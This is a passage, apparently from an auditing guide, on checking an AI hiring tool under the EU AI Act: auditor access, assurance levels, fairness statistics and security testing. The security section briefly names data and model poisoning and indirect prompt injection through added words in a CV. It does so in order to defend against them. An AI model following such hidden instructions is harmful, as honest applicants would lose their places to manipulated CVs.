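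Suppose the notified body tests the hospital's entrance cameras and finds that they occasionally mistake a visitor for a banned person. If neither the training data nor further tests explain the errors, the body would have good grounds to ask for access to the model. If its tests found no errors, it would have much weaker grounds, even though access to the model might reveal a hidden fault. The rule protects trade secrets, but it makes the deepest check hardest to justify when the system appears to be working well.

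The auditor of the ranking tool has none of these powers, because hiring systems do not go through Annex VII. A private auditor sees only what the contract allows. A market surveillance authority can demand documentation and logs, but the hospital can't count on it to do so before a purchase. If the hospital wants the auditor to inspect data and interview engineers, it should agree on that access with the company before the audit begins.

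### The confidentiality objection

Companies have reasons to resist deeper access. A leak could give a competitor the model or the data, or expose personal information in applicants' CVs. When Google lobbied on the draft AI Act in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and propose three kinds of safeguard.

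One technical safeguard is to have the auditor run tests on the company's servers through an interface that returns results without letting anyone copy the model. The auditor might first write the tests using a mock model and mock data, then have the company run them on the real ones. But a determined person could use some results to reconstruct parts of the model, so the company needs a way to challenge particular requests. Designing an interface that is both secure and flexible enough was still an open research problem in 2024.

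Another is to bring the auditor to the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors already do at nuclear facilities. Legal safeguards are also available, such as the confidentiality agreements and penalties that financial auditing has long relied on. Casper and colleagues point out that a company's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit those employees.

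Brundage and colleagues add that if these measures fail to persuade a company and it refuses access without adequate reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do. For the ranking tool, this could mean reporting that the company had not shown its training data to be representative. That seems fairer than leaving the point out, because a reader may take silence as approval.

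### The AI Assurance Levels

Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit's result. They wrote the levels for frontier developers, companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best available.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
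|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, plus some internal information | Problems that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of data and logs, staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
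| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and decisions | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Exceptionally sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, short-notice inspections and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

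Parts of this scheme transfer well to a hiring tool. At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word, whereas at AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. A hospital reading an audit report needs to know which level the audit reached. The warning about examining only a company's least problematic product also applies, because the software company might submit its standard tool for audit while selling the hospital a version adapted to medical jobs.

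Other parts are less suited to hiring tools. The upper levels mainly concern detecting secret training runs and hardware tampering, which matter much less for a company that ranks CVs. The costs could also exceed what a small supplier earns from the product, but they need not be so high, because a ranking tool does one job and the auditor may be able to inspect much of its training data. Reproducing the company's tests, interviewing staff and sampling complaints could bring an audit close to AAL-2 for far less than $1 million, though nobody has yet published a tested price for such an audit.

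The biggest gap in the levels is that they measure only how well an auditor understands the developer, though a hiring tool can do harm through the way an employer uses it. An AAL-3 audit of the software company might not include a visit to the hospital, where the recruiters stop at the thirtieth name. A useful scale for hiring tools would need to include whether the auditor had watched anyone use the tool.

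### Is the tested version the one in use?

An audit of version 4.1 is of little use to a hospital running version 4.3. When the hospital installs the software on its own computers, the auditor can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, for every file tested. The hospital can then calculate hashes for its own files and compare them with the auditor's. If a file has changed, its hash will differ.

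The audit has to cover more than the model. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes that alter a system's behaviour while its model stays the same. In the ranking tool, these might be a new PDF reader, a different minimum score or a revised job description. The auditor should record all these settings along with the version number.

Often, though, the tool will run on the software company's servers, where the hospital can't see the files. The auditor can keep a set of CVs with their original scores and submit the same CVs to the live tool later. If an unchanged tool would always give the same CV the same score, any different score means the tool has changed. If its scores vary slightly by design, the auditor has to compare the overall pattern of scores.

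Identical scores on a sample of CVs do not prove that nothing has changed. If an update alters a proportion *p* of scores, the probability that a random sample of *n* CVs will miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 CVs, the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching a change that affects one CV in a hundred, but only a 26% chance if it affects one in a thousand. The sample should therefore include extra CVs from the groups that matter most, such as nurses who trained abroad. The auditor should also keep the CVs secret so that the company cannot give them special treatment.

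### When do the findings lapse?

An audit's findings can go out of date while the legal assessment remains valid. Retraining that the software company planned in advance needs no new conformity assessment, but an auditor who tested the system before retraining has not tested the retrained version. The audit report should state which version and settings the auditor examined and which changes would require a new test.

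Brundage and colleagues recommend checking more often the things that change faster. A company's management and safety culture might need a thorough review once or twice a year, a new release or serious incident should trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring should track the parts that change from day to day. If a condition that a finding depends on no longer holds, the auditor should downgrade or suspend the finding until someone rechecks it. They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to require this. For the ranking tool, one workable rule would be to repeat the main tests whenever more than a set share of the auditor's CVs moved into or out of the top thirty.

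Findings can also become outdated when the software has not changed. If the hospital begins recruiting in a country whose diplomas the tool has never processed, the old accuracy figure no longer describes its applicants. The Act's definition of a substantial modification covers changes to the system, so a change in who applies would not by itself trigger a new assessment. The company's monitoring after sale is supposed to detect a fall in accuracy, but the hospital will know about its recruitment campaign months earlier and can ask for a new test before the first applications arrive.

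## How can an auditor measure effects on vulnerable groups?

An auditor can measure effects on vulnerable groups by comparing how often a system selects, rejects or misjudges people in each group. Calculating these rates is simple, but deciding which groups to compare is harder, and finding out who belongs to them is often harder still.

### Choosing the groups

The AI Act does not define a vulnerable group. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Elsewhere the Act links vulnerability to age, disability, a person's social or economic situation, and an imbalance of power between that person and the organisation using the system. Discrimination law is more specific. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex, ethnic or social origin, language, religion,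 disability, age and sexual orientation.

The auditor of the hospital's ranking tool should include nurses who trained abroad, even though they are not on that list. EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Low scores for unfamiliar diplomas would mostly affect people of foreign origin. A surgeon with a foreign diploma could be vulnerable when this tool ranks applicants, even though they may not be in everyday life.

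The auditor should start from the legally protected grounds, then add groups that the system could plausibly fail, such as people with career breaks. It helps to write down each group and the reason for including it before seeing any results. Otherwise the company or the auditor could pick the comparisons that look best.

European standards may eventually help. According to ETUC, the draft standard on risk management explicitly addresses the needs of vulnerable people, and the draft on bias will define ways to measure bias. The bias draft covers only bias that the provider or deployer did not intend.

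### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law, gives an example in its *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of official answers about US guidelines from 1978. An employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75.

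Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", so only the American Indian figure would prompt questions. The EEOC calls this a rule of thumb for finding serious discrepancies, and the ratio alone does not establish whether an employer has broken the law. EU law sets no fixed ratio, so an auditor in Europe who uses 0.8 should describe it as a convention.

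A ratio above 0.8 can also hide a large difference. Suppose an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94. Yet the employer rejects Hispanic applicants 2.5 times as often. The EEOC would treat this as adverse impact if the figures came from a large sample. When a system accepts most people, the auditor should also compare rejection rates.

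The impact ratio also depends on where recruiters stop reading the ranked list. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one group's average is 2 points lower. If the hospital interviewed everyone above the higher-scoring group's average, the impact ratio would be about 0.84. If it interviewed only candidates who scored as well as the top 3% of that group, the ratio would fall to about 0.62. The auditor should therefore measure selection at the thirtieth name, where the hospital's recruiters usually stop, rather than rely on average scores.

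In June, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule were unconstitutional. It argued that liability based on unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example was the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which had to choose between using the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better and discarding them because of race.

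That is a serious objection to some responses to a low ratio, but a much weaker objection to measuring the ratio. If the tool ranks foreign-trained nurses too low because it misreads their diplomas, the company can correct the software without adjusting anyone's score by origin. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) noted that the opinion also leaves private and state-law claims in place. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

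### Small groups

Suppose 1,000 nurses who trained in the country and 50 who trained abroad apply to the hospital in one year. The tool places 400 of the first group and 15 of the second in the top thirty for a vacancy. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.75.

With only 50 people in one group, chance could easily produce this result. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. A common approximation is:

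ratio × exp(±1.96 × √[(1 − *p*₁)/*x*₁ + (1 − *p*₂)/*x*₂])

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the selection rates and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the numbers selected. The interval runs from about 0.49 to 1.15, so foreign-trained nurses might be about half as likely to be selected as the others, or slightly more likely.

If 500 foreign-trained nurses had applied and the tool had selected 150, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the interval would shrink to about 0.64 to 0.87. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap. It includes 0.8, so the auditor can report a difference but cannot be confident that the underlying ratio is below four-fifths. Adding only foreign-trained nurses would never exclude 0.8, because the selection rate of the other 1,000 is also uncertain. Both groups would have to be nearly six times as large to exclude it.

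*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, a statistical study from the rule's early years, found that the rule could often produce large errors in both directions. With the hospital's figures, if the tool gave everyone a 40% chance, a group of 50 would still have an impact ratio of 0.75 or lower in about one year out of ten. If foreign-trained nurses had only a 30% chance, the ratio would still reach 0.8 in about four years out of ten.

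When numbers are very small, the EEOC checks whether changing one hire would reverse the result. In its example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, so the selection rate for Black applicants is 0.75 times the rate for white applicants. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the rate for Black applicants would have been higher. The agency would not act on such figures without other evidence.

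The guidelines (EEOC, 2024 edition) allow an employer with too few applicants to add results from a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere. The hospital could combine three years of nursing applications if the tool had not changed much in that time. Until the hospital has enough data, the auditor should report the result as inconclusive, because a wide interval that includes 1 is not evidence that the tool is fair.

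### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates ignore whether applicants were qualified. To take this into account, the auditor needs a separate judgement of each applicant, which the experienced recruiters who help test the tool's accuracy can provide. Four further quantities can then be calculated for each group:

- The base rate is the share of applicants who are qualified.
- The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects.
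- The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects.
- Precision is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.

Calibration applies the idea of precision to scores. A tool is calibrated across groups if a given score corresponds to the same likelihood of the outcome in each group. For example, if 60% of locally trained nurses who score 72 are qualified, 60% of foreign-trained nurses who score 72 should be too.

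These measures all seem reasonable, but a tool usually cannot satisfy them all. Suppose the recruiters judge 40% of the locally trained nurses and 30% of the foreign-trained nurses to be qualified, and the tool gives these results:

| | Trained in the country | Trained abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Qualified | 400 | 150 |
| Qualified and selected | 320 | 120 |
| Unqualified and selected | 80 | 30 |
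| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 8.6% |
| Selection rate | 40% | 30% |

The tool fails to select the same share of qualified nurses in each group, and a selected nurse is equally likely to be qualified in either group. But its false positive rates differ between the groups, and its impact ratio is 0.75.

This follows from the definitions. In a group with base rate *p*, qualified people whom the tool selects make up *p*(1 − FNR) of all applicants, where FNR is the false negative rate. Unqualified people whom it selects make up (1 − *p*)FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two. Rearranging gives:

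FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are equal. The false positive rates can then match only if the base rates do, or if the tool never selects an unqualified applicant, which no real hiring tool achieves.

Correcting one difference between the groups therefore creates another. If the company raised the false positive rate for foreign-trained nurses to 13.3% and kept the false negative rate the same, precision for this group would fall to 72%. If it selected 40% of them to match the other group, it would select 200 people, but only 150 in the group are qualified, so precision could not exceed 75%.

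An auditor has to decide which error matters most and explain why. For the hospital's tool, the false negative rate seems the best main measure, because when the tool rejects a qualified nurse, she loses an interview and the hospital loses a good candidate. A police force using face recognition might care more about false positives, which can lead officers to stop the wrong person. Calibration by itself is a weak guarantee. If the tool gave every foreign-trained nurse a score of 30, and 30% of them were qualified, the scores would be calibrated but wouldn't help the hospital tell which of those nurses were qualified.

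The auditor should also question the base rates. If "qualified" means that an earlier employer hired the person, the difference between 40% and 30% may partly reflect earlier discrimination. Ordinary hiring records also don't show how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Selection rates are much easier to obtain, which helps explain why audits of hiring tools rely on them heavily.

### Combining results and making many comparisons

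Combining data helps auditors measure effects on small groups but can conceal harm in particular jobs. The best evidence of this comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from the company pymetrics. Its software recommended or rejected applicants based on online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and trust. The data covered 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

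Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, counting an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and about a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions. The corresponding figures for Asian applicants were 5.3% and 15%. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most selected group in the affected positions, about 40,800 more of their applications would have passed.

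These disparities appeared even though the games did not ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The result does not show that the company broke the law, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well. It also concerns games rather than CVs, but it is strong evidence against relying on a combined figure, as New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to allow. The hospital's auditor should examine surgeons, nurses and cleaners separately before combining the results.

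Splitting the data also raises the risk of false alarms. An auditor who makes twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the tool treats every group alike. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive findings. The correction reduced the share of positions showing adverse impact from 17.6% to 10.6% for Black applicants and from 6.1% to 0.8% for Hispanic applicants.

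Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes it easier to miss real harm. A sensible compromise is to choose a few main comparisons in advance, apply the correction to them, and treat any other finding as a lead to check on new data.

The auditor should also check subgroups where traits overlap. Suppose equal numbers of locally trained women, foreign-trained women, locally trained men and foreign-trained men apply. The tool selects 50% of locally trained women and 30% of foreign-trained women, but 30% of locally trained men and 50% of foreign-trained men. The selection rate is 40% for women, for men and for each training group, yet foreign-trained women are selected much less often than locally trained women. The EEOC does not require comparisons of such subgroups because it considers a procedure that is fair to each broad group unlikely to harm a subgroup. This may often be true, but a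 tool that combines dozens of details from a CV can produce exceptions. Five traits with two values each define 32 subgroups, many of them too small for statistical analysis, so the auditor should choose overlaps where there is a specific reason to expect a disadvantage.

### Access to sensitive data

All these comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group. The hospital will usually have applicants' age and place of training, but probably not their ethnic origin, disability or sexual orientation. EU data protection law treats the last three as special categories of personal data and prohibits their use unless an exception applies.

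The original AI Act contained such an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed the data to find and correct bias. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council put it in a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI. The hospital can therefore now test its own use of the tool, provided that the processing is strictly necessary and meets all of these conditions:

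- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The hospital restricts re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people with confidentiality obligations can see the data, and the hospital documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The hospital deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
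- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The ban on access by other parties complicates outside audits because Article 4a does not mention auditors. A private auditor working on the hospital's instructions might argue that it is not another party, but the wording leaves this unclear. It would be safer for the auditor to write the analysis code, have authorised hospital staff run it, and receive only group totals. The auditor would still need a way to check that the staff ran the right code on the right records. The deletion rule also makes repeat audits harder, because the hospital may have to collect the data again.

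Article 4a permits deployers to process sensitive data but does not require them to look for bias. Article 10 does require the software company to look for it. Neither the deployer nor the software company can use Article 4a to obtain information that applicants never gave.

### Working without trait data

The most direct way to get demographic information is to ask applicants to volunteer it, but many will decline. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues believe this led them to underestimate adverse impact, since they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race.

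Applicants who answer the question may also differ from those who leave it blank. An auditor can compare the two groups' selection rates without using any sensitive data. A large gap would suggest that those who answered are not typical. The auditor could also recruit outside volunteers to submit their CVs to the tool. These volunteers may feel freer to refuse than people who want a job at the hospital, but they may not resemble its real applicants.

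An auditor can also infer a trait from a proxy, such as ethnic origin from a surname or postcode. Misclassification usually makes a disparity look smaller. If two equally large groups have selection rates of 40% and 30%, and a proxy puts 80% of each group in the right category, the apparent rates would be 38% and 32%, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.84. The tool would then pass the four-fifths test only because the proxy was inaccurate. If the errors are related to selection, they can distort the result in either direction. For instance, a nurse who takes a local surname on marriage may also have more local experience than others from the same country. Inferring an identifiable person's ethnic origin may itself count as processing special-category data, so using a proxy does not necessarily avoid Article 4a.

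Paired test applications require no data about real people. The auditor submits two CVs identical except for one detail, such as the applicant's name, and looks for differences in the result. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this method to test fourteen large language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each of about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

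A pair shows a preference only when the model gives the two applicants different answers. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose the white-named applicant but not the Black-named one in 953 pairs, and the reverse in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.1% of all 24,024 pairs, so the gap is 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results were no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. In a similar comparison of men and women, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women.

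An auditor cannot assume that bias will favor the same groups it has historically favored, or that a result for one model will hold for its successor. The practical importance of a gap in success rates also depends on how selective the tool is. A gap of 2.1 percentage points gives an impact ratio of about 0.96 if the preferred group's success rate is 50%, but about 0.79 if that rate is 10%.

Gao and colleagues tested models with a short instruction, not commercial hiring products, which add their own data and filters. Their method also detects only the effect of the detail the auditor changes. Real applicants from different groups may have different schools, career breaks or ways of describing the same job, and changing only the name on a CV will miss any harm that comes from those differences. For the hospital, a better test would replace a local nursing diploma with a foreign one that a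 nursing expert has confirmed is equivalent.

### Harms that group averages miss

The limits of these comparisons are clearest for disability. The US guidelines on selection rates do not cover disability or age. Even where the data exist, "disabled applicants" is too broad a group for one average to mean much. It includes blind people who use screen readers, people with dyslexia, and people with a two-year gap in their CV after an illness. A tool could treat most of them well but prevent blind applicants from uploading a CV.

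People who give up at that stage may never appear in the selection rate. Under the EEOC's definition, anyone who withdraws no longer counts as an applicant, although an employer may have to justify requirements that disproportionately discourage one group. The hospital's auditor should count how many people start an application and how many finish, then try to complete one with a screen reader and a keyboard but no mouse. If the process includes timed games like those of pymetrics, the auditor should check whether slow hand movements lower the score for a job that doesn't require speed.

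EU employment law also entitles disabled applicants to reasonable accommodation, which means adjustments that suit the individual. Group statistics can't show whether the hospital provides them. The auditor can test this by requesting an adjustment, such as extra time or an assessment by a person, and recording how long the hospital takes to respond and whether the applicant loses their place in the ranking.

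An audit of one employer would also miss the harm of repeatedly rejecting the same person. Among people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, the software rejected 4% every time, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Some employers shared the same model. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. These figures show that an applicant who tries several employers may not be getting several separate chances. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the rejections were mistaken, because they did not know whether these people would have done the jobs well. To detect repeated rejection, an auditor would need the software company's records for many of its customers.

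Consulting affected people can reveal which problems to measure. In an audit of a hospital's hiring system, for example, foreign-trained nurses might explain that one qualification has three English translations, and the auditor could then test pairs of CVs that differ only in the translation used. Disabled applicants might report that the website logs them out before they can finish the form. A dozen interviews cannot establish how common either problem is. People who have already given up on the website are the hardest to find, so the auditor should approach disability organisations and nurses' associations as well as the hospital's current applicants.

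## How can an auditor check a system's security?

An auditor can check a system's security by listing what an attacker might want from it, finding out who can access those things, and hiring specialists to attack it under agreed rules. When auditors test accuracy and fairness, they mostly assume that people use the system honestly. But some applicants have a reason to cheat a hiring tool, because a place in the top thirty may lead to a job.

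### The threats in Article 15

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. The protection must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, it must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI. CEN and CENELEC's draft European standard on the subject, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines the main kinds of attack.

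In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. False hiring records could teach the hospital's ranking tool to favour graduates of one nursing college. The draft's definition also covers data a system looks up while running, such as a list of recognised diplomas. If someone removed a college from that list, its graduates would get low scores and probably never learn why.

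Model poisoning affects ready-made components used in training, such as a language model that the software company obtained from another developer. The finished tool might pass every routine test but misjudge only certain CVs, and every employer that bought it would have the same fault in its copy.

Adversarial examples are inputs with a small change that causes a large, unwanted change in the result. An applicant might add words to a CV that raise its score but mean nothing to a recruiter. If the tool uses a language model, the added words could be an instruction to that model, which the draft calls indirect prompt injection. The hospital's recruiters seldom read past the thirtieth name, so each manipulated CV that enters the top thirty pushes out an honest applicant.

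A confidentiality attack extracts or infers information that should stay secret. An attacker might work out from the tool's responses that a particular nurse's CV was in the training data, or copy applicants' files from a badly protected server without touching the model. Either way, the nurse's employer could find out that she had been looking for another job. A stolen CV might also reveal her address or the illness behind a career break.

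The Act also lists model flaws, which seems to be a general category for other weaknesses in the model that an attacker could exploit.

A note to the draft's definition of cybersecurity risk could mislead an auditor because it refers to harm to "an organization", although the introduction also mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A manipulated ranking may deprive a nurse of an interview without harming the software company. The auditor should therefore rate each threat by its effect on applicants as well as on the company.

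### Assets and suppliers

The audit should start with a list of assets, meaning everything that needs protection. For the ranking tool, these include the training records, the model, applicants' CVs, the scores, the logs, and settings such as the minimum score. The auditor then asks who could read or change each one, and what would happen to applicants if the wrong person did.

Some of those people work for suppliers. The software company may rent servers, license a language model and use someone else's PDF reader. Under Article 25 of the Act, as amended in 2026, a provider and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. The auditor should read these agreements and check whether each supplier must report newly discovered weaknesses, and how quickly.

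The duty does not cover suppliers who publish free, open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The company may have no agreement for a free PDF reader, so it has to watch for security announcements and test updates itself. The auditor can pick one recent announcement about such a component and ask what the company did and when.

### Access controls and logs

Next, the auditor compares the accounts that can change the model, data or settings with the staff who need to do so. An account that still works for an engineer who left in March is a failure, even if nobody has used it since. The hospital's accounts need the same check, because a recruiter who handles cleaning jobs has no reason to download every surgeon's CV.

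To test the logs, the auditor can choose several recent changes to the training data and trace each one to a named person and an approval. The auditor can also try something harmless that the system should forbid, such as opening a restricted test file from an ordinary account. The system should block and record the attempt, and someone should notice it. If administrators can edit the log, it is poor evidence of what they did.

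### Adversarial tests

The auditor can then hire specialists to attack the tool. A written agreement should state what they may attack, when they must stop, and what counts as success. For the ranking, success might mean getting a fictitious applicant with no nursing qualification into the top thirty. The specialists should work on a copy of the tool's current version with invented applicants, so that no real person loses an interview. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information with penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission.

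The draft standard has separate clauses on testing for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model. Another clause covers combined tests and red teams, which are groups of specialists who simulate attacks. Combined tests matter because an attacker can use one weakness to reach another. For example, someone who exploits an ordinary security weakness to steal a password could then use it to alter the training data.

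The draft also specifies how much the tests should assume an attacker knows. An applicant sees only the upload form, but a former engineer may know how the tool calculates scores. Testers with access to the model's internals can usually find failures faster than either. The audit report should state which of these levels of knowledge the testers had, because a tool that withstands attacks by applicants may still be vulnerable to a former engineer.

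A defence can itself harm applicants. A filter that rejects suspicious CVs may also reject honest ones that have an unusual layout or extra text for screen readers. The auditor should run a large set of honest CVs through the filter and compare rejection rates between groups.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts to manipulate the ranking, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one success. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this limit, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

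A rate just under 1% may still be too high. If 200 applicants a year tried the same kind of attack, each with a 1% chance of success, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. The hospital might tolerate one undeserved interview, but hardly a 1% chance per attempt of someone downloading every CV.

The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent. If the testers wrote ten manipulated CVs and submitted each one thirty times to a tool that always gives the same CV the same score, they would have only ten distinct results, and the upper limit would be about 26%. Three hundred small variations on one idea would be better, but they could still all fail for the same reason.

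Even 300 varied attempts provide evidence only about attacks like those the testers tried. A new technique may succeed much more often, and a real attacker can learn from each failure and change the next attempt. The auditor should give some testers time to adapt in this way and report their results separately, without the 1% figure. A buyer can use a specific finding, such as "No success in 300 attempts of these types, against version 4.1, by testers who saw only what applicants see", but not a general claim that the tool is secure.

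### Incidents and repairs

Because no test can rule out every attack, the auditor also has to check what happens after one succeeds. Under the draft standard, an event is a cybersecurity incident if it compromised the system or could have done so. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, requires actual harm, such as serious harm to someone's health or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The auditor should ask for the company's records of both kinds of incident. If a company has thousands of users but has recorded no near misses, it may not be looking for them.

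An exercise gives better evidence than a written plan. The auditor could tell the company that a fictitious employer has found strange rankings going back three weeks. The staff would have to find the affected vacancies, stop using the faulty version, restore a clean one, and warn customers. Restoring the software doesn't help a nurse who has already lost a job to someone else, so the hospital should practise its part too, including how it would reconsider applicants whom the manipulated ranking had pushed below thirtieth place.

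After the company repairs a weakness, the testers should repeat the attack that worked and try variations on it, since a repair may block only the exact example in their report. They also need to repeat the main accuracy and fairness tests, because retraining the model to ignore manipulated wording, for instance, might change the scores of honest applicants. If the repair counts as a substantial modification, the company must carry out a new conformity assessment.

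### The Cyber Resilience Act

A provider may be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices. Under Article 42(3), which the 2026 amendment added to the AI Act, a high-risk system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of that Act.

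A recital in the amendment summarises those conditions. The system and the manufacturer's processes must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. Even then, the shortcut applies only as far as the EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer states that the product complies, covers Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the European Union repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible. The rule doesn't extend to Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

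Without the shortcut, the software company might have to prove twice that it controls access, installs updates and deals with reported weaknesses. These ordinary precautions matter a great deal for an AI system, because stealing a password may be easier than poisoning a model. A small company could spend the money the shortcut saves on adversarial tests.

But a general product check could confirm all those precautions without anyone testing whether a CV can manipulate the ranking. An applicant can attempt that attack through the ordinary upload form, without breaking into the system. The draft AI standard covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so providers are evidently expected to need both kinds of protection.

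The condition about the declaration answers this objection in principle, but the manufacturer writes the declaration, so whether the condition works in practice depends on the evidence behind it. The hospital should ask which of Article 15's threats the declaration covers and request a summary of the tests for each. If the company has evidence only about passwords and updates, it has not shown that the tool can resist a manipulated CV. A tool that the company offers purely as an online service may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and would then have to meet Article 15 directly.

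### The European draft standard

The AI cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still unfinished. The European standards bodies sent the draft out for comment in May 2026, and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page on the draft from the German standards institute DIN, lists 15 July as the end of the German public enquiry. The standard had not been published by October.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure to speed up work on AI standards. If the enquiry on a draft is positive, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. That would give auditors a standard sooner, but the first edition could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

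Auditors can use the draft as a checklist in the meantime, although following it gives a provider no presumption of compliance. Even the final version will leave room for judgement. If a security technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets the provider use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The auditor has to decide whether the justification describes a real technical limit or just an expense the provider wanted to avoid.

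### California's cybersecurity audits

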